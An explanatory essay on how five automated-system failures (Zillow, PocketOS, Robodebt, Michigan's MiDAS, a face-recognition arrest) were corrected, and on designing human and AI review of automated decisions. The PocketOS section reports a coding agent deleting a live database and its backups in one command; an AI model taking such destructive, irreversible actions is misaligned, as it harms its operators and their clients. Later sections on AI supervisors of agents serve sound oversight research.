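A claimant who has to prove her case in the ordinary way may wait years and get back less than she lost. Five automated systems that went badly wrong left enough records to show how long the wait can be and what people recover. Two of them harmed the firms that used them. Zillow, a US property company, overpaid for thousands of houses, and an AI agent deleted the data of PocketOS, a small software company. The other three harmed individuals: people on benefits in Australia, people who had lost their jobs in Michigan, and a Tennessee grandmother whom police mistook for a bank fraudster.

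These deployments are well known because they failed, so they can show how harm arises and how hard it is to undo, but not how often automated decisions cause it.

Zillow's price forecasts, PocketOS's agent and the face-recognition search that led police to the wrong woman all used machine learning, in which a system learns patterns from data. The Australian scheme applied a fixed formula, and Michigan's system also appears to have run on written rules. These two harmed far more people than the other three.

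### Thousands of houses and one kind of mistake

Zillow, best known for its property listings, began buying houses in 2018, planning to resell each one within months. It told shareholders in a letter quoted by WRAL TechWire that its aim had been "to become a market maker, not a market risk taker". A market maker earns a little on each of many deals and tries not to depend on which way prices move, so Zillow was relying on its errors to average out.

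On 2 November 2021, Zillow announced that it would close its home-buying programme, Zillow Offers. Michigan Public (2021) reported that Zillow had bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter of that year and sold only 3,032. In its results for the quarter, Zillow Group (2021) wrote down the value of its houses by about $304 million, because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for.

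Zillow's write-down comes to about $31,000 for each home it bought in the quarter. Independent errors could hardly have produced a loss that large. If each valuation had typically been wrong by $30,000, and as likely to be too low as too high, the errors on 9,680 homes would mostly have cancelled, leaving a total gain or loss of around $3 million, or about $300 a home. Zillow lost a hundred times as much, so most of its errors must have gone in the same direction.

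Zillow overpaid for houses while prices were rising quickly. Carlson (2021), in *What the rest of us can learn from Zillow’s real estate stumbles*, notes that a national index of house prices had risen nearly 20% in the year to August, its biggest annual rise ever. Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, said that "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated". According to ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business*, the company had found it too hard to predict prices six months or more ahead. An error in forecasting the whole market affects every house at once, so buying more houses doesn't reduce the risk.

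Sellers' choices may have added to Zillow's losses. Owners could turn down offers that were too low and had good reason to accept offers that were too high, so Zillow would have bought too many overvalued houses even if its forecasts had been right on average. Anyone who makes offers by formula faces this risk, which Barton's statement didn't mention. Such a buyer has to check whether its valuations were accurate for the houses it bought, not just across all houses.

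Zillow found the problem fairly quickly because the losses were in its own accounts, and it paused the business about two weeks before closing it. It still expected to lose another $240–265 million in the fourth quarter, mainly on homes it hadn't yet bought. RISMedia (2021) reported that the overpriced homes included some that Zillow had only agreed to buy. When a firm signs contracts in advance, the delay in Christiano's formula continues even after everyone knows about the fault.

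Nobody reimbursed Zillow, and the people who sold it their houses kept the high prices it had paid. The company could afford the losses, which came to roughly $550 million over the two quarters, about a sixth of the $3.2 billion it held in cash and investments. Its shareholders could also have spread their savings over other companies. Its staff were less well protected, because they couldn't spread the risk of losing a job in the same way. Zillow said it would cut a quarter of its workforce of more than 6,400, or about 1,600 people. So even when a firm bears the loss, part of it can fall heavily on individuals.

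### A database deleted in nine seconds

PocketOS makes reservation and payment software for car-rental businesses. It used Cursor, a coding agent running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. On 24 April 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the agent sent a single command to Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. The command deleted the live database and its backups in nine seconds.

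Railway at first indicated that it couldn't recover either of them, but by 27 April it had done so, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). In the meantime PocketOS had more than 30 hours of disruption. The outage effectively stopped some of PocketOS's clients from doing business, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds*. Those rental firms, which hadn't chosen the agent and couldn't supervise it, didn't get the lost time back when the data was recovered.

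A firm can absorb a hundred small coding mistakes, but losing the database could have closed this one, however many tasks the agent had previously done correctly. The wholesaler's one-in-a-million chance of losing $1 million poses the same problem, because the loss is too large and too rare to average out.

The backups should have made the loss even less likely. Suppose a company has a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing its main copy in a given year, and the same chance of losing its backup. If the two losses are independent, the chance of losing both is 1 in a million, but if one command can delete both copies, it is close to 1 in 1,000 again. In a post quoted in PC Gamer's *Here we go again*, PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote that the agent had deleted "all volume-level backups" along with the database. The backups therefore gave PocketOS no protection against this kind of mistake.

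Afterwards Railway extended its policy of waiting 48 hours before carrying out a deletion. That seems to be the most useful lesson of the case. The agent could still send the same command, but the customer would have two days to cancel it, which turns a possibly irreparable error into a nuisance. The delay works because a missing database is hard to overlook, and it would do little about an error that takes months to notice.

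### An average that was wrong every fortnight

Robodebt was the popular name for an Australian government scheme to recover overpaid benefits. It ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and reviewed payments made as early as 2010. A royal commission, a public inquiry with the power to compel evidence, reported on it in July 2023.

Benefits for working-age people in Australia depend on what they earn each fortnight, but the government's tax records gave only annual income. The scheme divided the annual figure by 26 and compared the result with what each person had reported at the time. If the average was higher, the department asked the person to explain the difference, sometimes with payslips that were several years old. If they couldn't, the department could treat the average as their actual income and demand money back.

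Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. She reported every fortnight's income correctly. To keep the sums simple, say the full benefit was A$550 a fortnight, less 60 cents for each dollar of income above A$150. (The real rules had more steps.)

| Each fortnight | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefits |
|---|---|---|
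| Her real income | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Income under averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | None | A$550 |
| Benefit due on her real income | None | A$550 |
| Benefit due on the averaged income | Not claimed | A$40 |

She earned A$26,000 in the year, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight, but she did not earn that amount in any of the 26 fortnights. On that income she would have been entitled to only A$40 each time instead of the A$550 she received. The formula therefore shows an overpayment of A$510 in each of 13 fortnights, a debt of A$6,630, when she actually owes nothing.

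Someone who earned A$1,000 every fortnight would have had no false debt, because her average matched her actual income. The errors fell on people whose earnings varied. Peter Whiteford, who analysed the scheme for the royal commission, wrote for Austaxpolicy that averaging would probably misstate the income of anyone without regular full-time work. It suited students particularly badly, because academic years and tax years start at different times. For people who claimed for only part of a year, averaging moved wages from the months when they were working into the months when they were claiming, so it could only make them look overpaid.

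Whiteford had warned about this in 2017. He told ANU Reporter, in *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*, that he had thought at the time "they can't possibly have done that".

Robodebt used no machine learning. An official with a calculator could have made the same mistake, but automation let the department make it on a huge scale. Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude* reports A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, or about A$4,000 each. The Robodebt Royal Commission's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* found that the department's use of averaging did not produce accurate results or comply with the law. The government's own statement, the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, quotes the commission's description of the scheme as "a crude and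 cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

The formula was simple enough for anyone to check, and many people did. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, says the scheme was already under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. Tribunals also ruled against averaging in many individual cases. But these appeals corrected individual debts without changing the system, and the government kept using the formula for almost three more years. It stopped in November 2019, when it also conceded in the Federal Court that a debt it had raised against Deanna Amato was invalid.

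In 2020 the government promised to refund about A$720 million it had collected. It also settled a class action, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth*, for another A$112 million, and the Federal Court approved the settlement in 2021. After the royal commission uncovered new evidence, the lawyers went back to court, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay A$475 million more. Shared equally among 400,000 people, the first settlement would be A$280 each before legal costs, and the second nearly A$1,200.

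For someone who paid a false debt and suffered no other harm, a refund plus an additional payment almost fully repairs the harm, though late. But no settlement can make up for the loss of a child, and the commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

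The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, thought a scheme to compensate people according to what each had suffered would be too complex to set up. SBS reported that she recommended higher benefit rates instead, and that one welfare group said victims still needed compensation. The group had a point, because higher rates help people who are on benefits now, many of whom never received a Robodebt notice. Many who received one have since left the system. Hicks's hope that later policies would make up for earlier losses had the same weakness.

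### What Michigan's 93% covers

Michigan's unemployment agency had already made similar mistakes. In October 2013 it began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, to decide whether people had claimed unemployment benefits fraudulently. The system also reviewed six years of earlier claims, some dating from 2007. There is less evidence about how MiDAS worked than there is for Robodebt. Michigan Capitol Confidential, reporting on a later audit, mentions "rules established in MiDAS", which fits a system that followed written rules instead of learning from past cases.

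MiDAS's best-known error rate, 93%, applies only to fraud findings that no human had reviewed. Michigan acknowledged that rate, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*. There were about 50,000 fraud findings in all between October 2013 and August 2015. By early 2017 the state had confirmed that more than 20,000 of them, or roughly 40%, were false, and it was still checking others.

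The 93% figure is the share of MiDAS's accusations that were false, not the share of all the people it examined that it got wrong. A system could examine a million honest claimants and wrongly accuse 20,000 of them, while also catching 1,500 people who did cheat. It would have cleared 98% of the honest claimants, yet 93% of the people it accused would be innocent. An agency could truthfully publish either number, but a person who has been accused needs the 93% figure, and so does anyone deciding whether to take her wages.

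Accounts of the case also give a separate figure of 92%. Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) traces it to the state auditor, who found that only 8% of appeals ended with the fraud finding upheld. This is weaker evidence about the system as a whole, because people who know they are innocent are more likely to appeal. But the auditor also found that in 2014 the agency hadn't properly notified people of the accusations, so some missed the deadline to appeal.

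Claimants usually suffered serious consequences before anyone had heard their side. According to the Michigan Attorney General (2022), paychecks, income tax refunds and other assets were wrongly seized without due process (the legal right to a fair procedure). The state later admitted that nobody had double-checked the computer's conclusions and that large fines had been added automatically. Bridge Michigan described a woman near Detroit who declared bankruptcy and an electrician whose wife cried before Christmas after the state told him he owed $13,000.

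The agency began to repair the harm in early 2017, when it settled a federal lawsuit and agreed to review its findings. A lawyer in that case expected more than 35,000 people to have their findings reversed, and many of them to get refunds. Compensation took longer. Claimants had sued the state in 2015, in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, and the state fought them for seven years. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that they could claim damages. The attorney general agreed that October to pay $20 million, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024.

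The University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) says that the state will refund the plaintiffs more than 100% of what it had falsely claimed they owed. But many of the roughly 40,000 people the school says were wrongly accused don't qualify. Under the terms described by the AI Incident Database, the fraud finding had to date from between October 2013 and August 2015, and the state had to have seized the person's money on or after 9 March 2015. Michigan Public (2022) adds that this had to be the first time the state took money from them. A worker whose wages were first seized in 2014 therefore got no share of the $20 million, even though she had suffered the same error for longer. She may have got her money back through the earlier review.

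### A match to a fake identity card

In April and May 2025, a woman using false identification committed fraud at several banks in and around Fargo, North Dakota. Police in neighbouring West Fargo ran the photo from a fake ID through Clearview AI, a face-recognition system that uses machine learning to search billions of photos from the internet. The search returned Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee who says she had never been to North Dakota.

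A match of this kind is weak evidence. Suppose a database holds five billion photos, and only one in 100 million looks enough like the suspect for the system to suggest it. That still leaves about 50 photos of other people, and the suspect may not be in the database at all. Here the photo also came from a fake ID rather than directly from the woman at the bank counter. In a complaint she later filed, Lipps said that her build, facial features and tattoos differed from those of the woman in the surveillance footage, according to ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026).

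West Fargo police passed the match to detectives in Fargo. Dave Zibolski, then Fargo's police chief, told reporters that the detectives wrongly assumed somebody had also submitted the surveillance photos for comparison. In Sottile's *Police used AI facial recognition to arrest a Tennessee woman*, he says that his officers also took investigative steps that didn't depend on AI. Lipps's lawyers say they have seen no sign that anyone checked whether she had travelled to North Dakota. A prosecutor then brought charges and a judge signed the warrant, which Zibolski at first cited in his department's defence. But if each of them relied on the same file, their agreement added little evidence beyond the original match.

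Most of the dates below come from a police timeline in *Woman files $10 million lawsuit against City of Fargo and Police detective* (Coen, 2026).

| Date in 2025 | Event | Days in custody |
|---|---|---|
| 14 July | Police arrest Lipps in Tennessee | 0 |
| 30 October | She arrives at the jail in Fargo | 108 |
| 5 December | Fargo police learn, by their account, that she is in custody | 144 |
| 12 December | Her lawyer offers evidence that she may be innocent | 151 |
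| 24 December | The jail releases her | 163 |

Her bank records placed her in Tennessee at the time of the crimes. She was free within twelve days of her lawyer raising this evidence. She had spent the previous five months in jail, although the records had existed the whole time.

The false match may not account for all of those days. According to her complaint, Tennessee held her while it dealt with alleged probation violations from an earlier, unrelated matter. Fargo police say they can't tell whether that caused the delay or whether she fought extradition. Her lawyers say they have seen an email notifying North Dakota officials of the arrest the day it happened. After she reached Fargo, a court set bail at $100,000, which she couldn't pay.

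Lipps regained her freedom but little else. She says she lost her home, her car and her other belongings while she was in jail. Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026) reports that she left with no coat and four cents. The court dismissed the charges without prejudice, so prosecutors can bring them again. In March 2026 Zibolski admitted to errors and apologised to the community, but not to Lipps, because the investigation was still open. In *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest* (Ratanpal, 2026), her lawyer, Dane DeKrey, said that the police had never formally withdrawn their suspicion of her.

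She sued the city and a detective for $10 million in September 2026. Fargo denies her allegations and has asked the judge to dismiss the case for good. She has some reason for hope, because a federal judge in Kentucky let a similar lawsuit go ahead in November (ID Tech, *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed*, 2026). Almost a year after her release, the city has not paid her any compensation.

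Fargo corrected its procedures fairly quickly. The Fargo Police Department's *Facial Recognition Technology Use* (2026), a policy dated 25 March, treats a match as "an investigative lead only". Before a case goes to a prosecutor, a supervisor must confirm that independent evidence supports it. Detectives may no longer use other police departments' face-recognition systems. These changes should help the next person whose photo comes up, but, as with retraining, they do very little for the person who suffered the error.

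Another woman had to disprove the same mistaken match three times, once for each county that charged her. ACLU of Maryland, a civil liberties group, says that police arrested Kimberlee Williams in Oklahoma in 2021 after face recognition wrongly linked her to bank fraud in Maryland. One county dropped its charges that October, but she spent another two months in jail fighting the charges that two other counties had brought based on the same mistaken identification.

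The ACLU counts Williams as the fourteenth person publicly known to have been wrongfully arrested in the United States because police relied on a false match. Nobody knows how many others there have been, so the count doesn't give an error rate. The total could be much higher, especially as Williams's case became widely known only in 2026.

### Why some errors ended sooner

| Case | Who bore the loss | What the errors had in common | Time taken to correct them | What came back |
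|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zillow | A firm making thousands of purchases a quarter | Price forecasts for one housing market | Months | Nothing, but the firm could afford it |
| PocketOS | A firm using an agent for its coding, and its clients | One command reached the data and the backups | Three days | The data, but not the lost business |
| Robodebt | Over 400,000 people, with one or a few debts each | One formula | Over four years to stop, then years of refunds | Money |
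| MiDAS | About 40,000 people, mostly with one finding each | One set of rules | About two years to stop, and ten to settle | Money, with more for some than for others |
| Lipps | One woman, once | Every later step relied on one match | Over five months to free her | Her liberty |

Every one of these failures had a common cause, including the ones that harmed firms. Zillow dealt with its system thousands of times, but its losses all came at the same time, and its cash is what protected it. PocketOS had less to fall back on, and another company's ability to recover deleted files may have saved it.

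The firms had an advantage mainly because they noticed their errors. Zillow's overpayments showed up as losses in its own accounts within a quarter, and PocketOS could see at once that its database was gone. The agencies had no such signal. Australia's government had introduced Robodebt as a budget measure, and Michigan wanted MiDAS to raise revenue as well as reduce fraud. Each false debt therefore looked like a success to them until somebody challenged it.

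Better technology would not have solved this. The two systems with fixed rules should have been the easiest to correct, because nobody had to collect data or retrain a model. The Australian government only had to stop dividing by 26, but that took more than four years because officials didn't act on what critics and tribunals told them. A learning system might have been worse in one respect. Whiteford could find Robodebt's flaw by thinking about the formula, but a trained model with the same bias against irregular earnings would have no formula to read. Critics would have had to compare many people's cases to find the pattern, and each claimant can see only her own.

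Errors probably last longer when they fall on someone other than the system's owner, but five cases can't prove it. In all three cases where individuals bore the loss, the organisation that made the error was a public body, with powers to seize wages or make arrests that Zillow and PocketOS don't have. Private firms that misjudge their customers might correct their errors sooner, because customers can leave, or later, because their errors are less likely to prompt a public inquiry. The accounts also come from people with something at stake. Zillow explained its own failure, Crane's posts were aimed at the companies he blamed, and much of what is public about Lipps comes from a complaint that Fargo disputes.

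## How much human review each kind of error calls for

A person checking the right documents, such as payslips or a bank statement, could have prevented several of these harms. But checking takes time and money, and reviewers miss errors too, so an organisation has to choose which decisions to check and when.

It can check in four main ways:

- Sampling after the fact: staff look at a random share of the decisions that have already taken effect.
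- Approval beforehand: a decision takes effect only once a person has agreed to it.
- Appeal: the person affected objects, and somebody looks at her case again.
- Staged release with a stop rule: a new system or update handles a small share of the work first, and the organisation halts it if it makes more than a set number of errors.

### Which check suits which error

Pooled errors usually need only sampling, because no single one matters much and the firm mainly wants to know how many there are. Suppose a large wholesaler sends a million invoices a year, or about 19,000 a week, and its staff check 100 of them each week. At the usual error rate of 1%, they find one error a week on average, and find five or more in a week only about once in six years. If a faulty update raises the rate to 10.7%, they have about a 99% chance of finding at least five in the first week. The firm can withdraw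 the update after losing about $200,000, instead of the $10.7 million it would lose over a full year. A firm with a tenth as many invoices would need the same 100 checks, because sample size matters far more than the share of invoices checked.

Reviewing a sample of decisions does very little to protect an individual benefits claimant. An agency that checks one decision in a hundred never looks at 99% of its wrongful benefit terminations, and it finds the rest after the money has stopped. When an error that falls on one person could make her lose her home, a human reviewer needs to check her file before the decision takes effect.

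That reviewer may still miss the mistake if the file lacks a crucial fact, so the claimant also needs an appeal in which she can supply it. An appeal alone may be enough for a harm that money can fully repair, such as an overcharge on a hotel bill. It isn't enough for people who never hear about the decision, like some of those Michigan accused of fraud, or for people who can't wait for the outcome.

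Common-cause errors call for staged release, because reviewers who aren't reliable enough to protect every claimant can still recognise a broken update. Suppose the benefits agency tries an update on 200 of its 10,000 files, and caseworkers check every result before it takes effect. If the update is as faulty as the wholesaler's, it gets about 21 of the 200 wrong. Caseworkers who catch only 60% of errors will find about 13 of them, compared with about one if the update were sound. If the agency stops the release once caseworkers have found six errors, it will halt the faulty update about 99% of the time, before it can cut off 1,070 people.

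A trial has to last until the errors show. Zillow learned what a house was worth only by reselling it, often months later, so a small first batch of purchases would not have warned it quickly. The trial also has to include enough of the people most at risk. A random sample of 200 files would contain only about ten from claimants with irregular earnings, too few to reveal that the system gets a tenth of such files wrong.

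Successful appeals can also trigger the stop rule. If a set number of them on the same ground had automatically paused Robodebt, it might have ended years earlier.

| Kind of error | Main check | What the check misses |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | Random sample after the fact | Most individual errors |
| Concentrated and easy to undo | Appeal | People who don't appeal |
| Concentrated and hard to undo | Approval beforehand, then appeal | Errors that both the reviewer and the claimant overlook |
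| Common-cause | Staged release with a stop rule | Errors that take a long time to show |

### When a check is worth its cost

Approval beforehand is the most expensive of these, so an organisation needs a way to decide which cases deserve it. A simple rule is to review a case beforehand if the review costs less than

**p × d × L × (1 − v) × w**

Here p is the chance that the decision is wrong, and d is the catch rate, the share of wrong decisions that a reviewer detects and corrects. L is the loss from a wrong decision, and v is the share of that loss that the bearer later gets back. The last term, w, gives extra weight to a loss that falls on one person, and equals 1 for a pooled loss. (An insurer deciding whether to ask for a check does a similar sum, but counts only the losses it covers.)

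| | Invoice | Benefit decision |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of error (p) | 1% | 1% |
| Catch rate (d) | 60% | 60% |
| Loss (L) | $100 | $5,000 |
| Share later restored (v) | 95% | 40% |
| Extra weight (w) | 1 | 3 |
| Value of a review | $0.03 | $54 |

Suppose a review takes fifteen minutes and costs $10, based on the $40 hourly labour cost that Chohlas-Wood (2026) assumes in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, a study of US food benefits. At that price, only the benefit decision is worth reviewing. Reviewing it is worth 1,800 times as much as reviewing the invoice, because the loss is 50 times as large, the share that nobody restores is 12 times as large, and the extra weight triples the result. Without the extra weight, the review would still be worth $18, which is more than it costs.

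The weight can be estimated. On the usual assumption that halving anyone's wealth does equal harm, taking half of one person's wealth does about 1.4 times as much harm as taking the same sum in tiny amounts from many equally wealthy people. The ratio is about 2 for taking 80% and about 3 for taking 94%. A weight of 3 therefore suits a claimant who loses nearly everything to the error, but is too high for one with savings.

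The result depends heavily on the share of errors that reviewers catch. If they catch only 10%, reviewing a benefit decision is worth $9, which is less than the review costs.

Choosing which cases to review can matter even more. The 1% error rate covers all 10,000 of the agency's decisions, but only claimants the system cuts off can wrongly lose their income. If it cuts off 500 people, 100 of them by mistake, then p is 20% for those 500, and each review is worth $1,080. Reviewing those 500 files costs $5,000, whereas reviewing all 10,000 would cost $100,000 and find no additional wrongful terminations. Even at a catch rate of 10%, each of the 500 reviews is worth $180.

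Sometimes a delay is better than a reviewer. Railway's 48-hour wait before deletions raises v, and nobody has to approve anything.

### How many errors reviewers catch

A catch rate of 60% is fairly optimistic. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians checked patient messages drafted by AI and caught between a quarter and a third of the planted errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts who checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos caught 44% of the errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings.

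False alarms like these are a serious problem when errors are rare. Experts with the same record who checked all 10,000 benefit decisions would catch 44 wrongful terminations and object to about 990 correct decisions. If they checked only the 500 terminations, they would still catch 44 wrongful ones but object to just 40 correct decisions.

People do worse when they know little about the subject and have already seen the system's answer. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, ran two experiments with AI models that were right 75% of the time, and told participants that the model was usually but not always right. In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four hard two-choice questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They got about 55% right on their own and 71% after questioning the model, so they would have scored higher by always accepting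 its answer.

Each participant faced exactly one question that the model had answered incorrectly when the researchers first asked it. People overcame the wrong answer in 72 of these 192 cases, or 38%, while random guessing would have been right in about half. In 20 of the 72, the model gave the right answer during the conversation. In another 12, the person was right by accident, by guessing or through other knowledge. In the remaining 40, or 21% of all 192 cases, questioning the model helped the person find the error. Participants who first read the model's arguments for both answers did better when the model was wrong, though not overall.

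In the second experiment, 106 freelancers spent about 20 minutes researching each of 48 questions online. They scored 73–74%, again no better than if they had accepted every answer the model gave. After their research they were more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones, and a $15 bonus for each correct answer didn't prevent this. Ten other people who never saw the model's answers also scored 73% on average, and the best two of them beat all 106 freelancers.

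These were 2023 models, and a trained caseworker knows far more about benefits than the participants knew about Lojban. But caseworkers tend to see a system's recommendation before they read the file. An agency could ask them to reach their own view first, at least in a sample of cases, and compare the results.

Experts don't always defer to a machine. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed research on judges who receive a computed risk score when they decide, for example, whether to release a defendant before trial. Most of these scores come from simple statistical formulas, not modern AI. The judges often overrode the advice, and the review found no sign of over-reliance. In the first randomised field trial, with a sample of 1,891, judges followed the advice 70% of the time, but their error rates with and without a score did not differ significantly.

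A judge who often overrides a system isn't necessarily catching its errors. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of 62 judges, some of whom outperformed the algorithm. These judges were less likely to release defendants with violent charges or aggravating circumstances. The judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail people with out-of-state addresses, which do little to predict a defendant's behavior. Counting overrides would not have distinguished the two groups.

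AI models can act as reviewers too. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, October 2026) tested five models as supervisors of AI agents that did office work for a simulated online shop. The supervisor saw each irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, before it happened, and could replace one action per task. Canale and Soulis then let the agent continue from that point five times with the replacement and five times with its original action. Of the 87 runs, 62 were heading for failure. On those runs, the supervisors raised the success rate by 30.6 to 45.5 percentage points. They raised false alarms on 1 to 8 of the 25 good runs, but did almost no damage to those runs.

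Every supervisor stepped in on at least 59 of the 62 failing runs, so the hard part was choosing the right moment and the right replacement. When OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol looked for a fix afterwards, knowing that the run had failed, its fixes raised the success rate by 45.2 points. Its live interventions raised it by only 30.6 points. It tended to step in early and have the agent read another document, so the agent could still make the same mistake later.

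A second look at a single action seems to help even when it comes from the same model. About two thirds of the failing runs came from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which was also one of the two best supervisors. The test covered honest mistakes by fairly small models, so it doesn't show how well a supervisor would do against an agent trying to deceive it.

In the benefit example, each percentage point of catch rate is worth 90 cents, so a $10 review is worth its cost if reviewers catch more than about 11% of errors. All these reviewers appear to catch that many, if their results carry over to benefits. Without the extra weight, they would have to catch a third, and the physicians might not. For an invoice, a check that catches 40% of errors is worth 2 cents, so even an AI supervisor would have to cost less than that.

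### Helping reviewers catch more

A reviewer's catch rate depends partly on how much work the reviewer does. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked drafts that each contained one wrong figure, with 25 drafts at each level of effort. It caught none of the errors without lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and 100% with nine. If a benefits reviewer improved as much, going from three lookups to nine would be worth about $47 per decision. An agency that cuts those lookups to save a few minutes may be losing money.

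Reviewers also catch more if they know where to look. Chohlas-Wood simulated checks on food benefits before US states pay them out, assuming that an ordinary check of one part of a file takes 10 minutes and corrects its errors half the time, while a check of a specific problem flagged by an AI system takes 5 minutes and succeeds 80% of the time. Choosing files by risk score alone cost about seven times as much as combining risk scores with AI flags in the median state where both methods met the target for payment errors. The assumed times and success rates account for part of that difference. An AI system also can't flag a job that an applicant never mentioned.

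When a reviewer sends a decision back to an AI system, the result depends on what the reviewer tells it. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) tested corrections to AI systems that make clinical decisions. In the hospital cases, the system resolved its first error 74% of the time after a structured correction, 26% after a bare rejection, and 24% with no intervention. But a new and potentially harmful problem followed 28% of the structured corrections, compared with 19% of the bare rejections, so someone has to check the corrected decision too.

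Cases where the person doesn't appeal need especially careful review. Courts often rule against defendants because they never responded. In a debt case, for example, a reviewer then has to test the creditor's claim without hearing the other side. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) found that an AI assistant raised reviewers' accuracy by 6% and cut their time by over 25%. A benefits agency could use similar help to review the files of claimants who don't reply to its letters.

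### What existing rules ask for

Article 7 of the European Union's AI Act requires the European Commission to consider criteria much like the terms of the formula before it adds a use of AI to the high-risk list. These include how severe the harm could be, how many people it could affect, whether they can opt out, how vulnerable they are and how easily someone could correct or reverse the outcome. In the formula, severity belongs in L, vulnerability in w and reversibility in v. The number of people affected matters more for deciding on a staged release.

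The EU's high-risk list treats invoice processing and benefit decisions differently, as the formula does. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that an agent that processes invoices isn't high-risk by default, while one that screens job applicants is. The list also includes systems that public authorities use to grant or withdraw essential benefits.

*Article 14* requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to the danger of trusting it too much, and override or stop it. The article sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, so an organisation could give its reviewers all these powers and they could still miss most errors.

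Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for instance by their faces. Two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. If each person independently catches 60% of false matches, the pair catches 84%. But if both rely on the same misleading photo, the second check may add nothing, as Lipps's case suggests.

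None of these duties applies yet. According to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), lawmakers have postponed the high-risk rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. The duties may also fit AI agents poorly. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt argue in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that the Act's approach to oversight doesn't suit systems meant to work largely without people.

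Researchers, AI companies and government institutes met in Singapore in May 2026 to discuss such agents and produced ten non-binding principles for managing the risks. These include human oversight and the ability to interrupt an agent while it works. The participants also warned that AI companies increasingly use AI to oversee AI, which makes it harder for people to verify the oversight.

In *The Controllability Trap*, Sahoo (2026) proposes a more specific rule for military agents, called an irreversibility budget. Each action gets a score between 0 and 1 for how irreversible it is. When the total reaches a limit set by the commander, the agent has to pause until a person authorises it to continue. In Sahoo's invented scenario, eight surveillance drones have a budget of 5 each but only 25 between them, so they can't all use their full allowance. The shared limit is a sensible precaution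 in case a single cause makes all the drones err at once.

The budget works well against small actions that add up to serious harm, which a person approving them one at a time might miss. It works less well against a single disaster, since a coding agent with a fresh budget of 5 could delete a live database, which scores 1, and keep working. Sahoo also wants agents to submit their planned actions and projected scores, which might reveal the deletion in time. A single total also doesn't show who bears the harm, since five points could mean a small loss for each of fifty people or ruin for five. A benefits agency would do better to give each claimant a separate budget, set low enough that stopping her whole income always requires a person's approval.

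Users also need some control over their agents. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) want people to be able to limit what an agent may do for them, step in while it works and contest the result, and want every important action to be traceable to the person who authorised it. They found few documented deployments in which actions were reliably traceable, limited and open to challenge.

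### Fatigue, blame and delay

People who approve thousands of correct decisions may stop looking for wrong ones. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) discuss how reviewers may, with practice, come to trust a system too much or see so many alerts that they begin to ignore them. Only 51 of the 274 randomised trials Wang and Baiocchi examined dealt with such changes, so a published figure for how many errors reviewers catch may describe people who are still new to the system.

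More accurate systems could make fatigue worse, because reviewers have fewer errors to find. Even the AI reviewer in *Counting the Bandages* checked less when the researchers told it errors were rarer. This is another reason to have staff review only the agency's 500 terminations, where one file in five is wrong instead of one in a hundred. The agency could also slip files with known errors into the pile and count how many its reviewers catch. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends tracking how often reviewers reject a system's output, their reasons and the time they spend. It adds that a high rejection rate isn't necessarily a good sign, so someone should also read some of the cases.

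Reviewers may also take the blame for errors they had little chance of preventing. If they catch 60 of the agency's 100 wrongful terminations, the other 40 go out with a reviewer's approval. The agency can then blame that reviewer, even if she had two minutes for each file and no power to ask for a payslip. EU law has a similar problem, *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues. The Act expects companies that build high-risk systems to make overseers aware of over-reliance, but this does too little about causes in the system's design and in the place where people use it.

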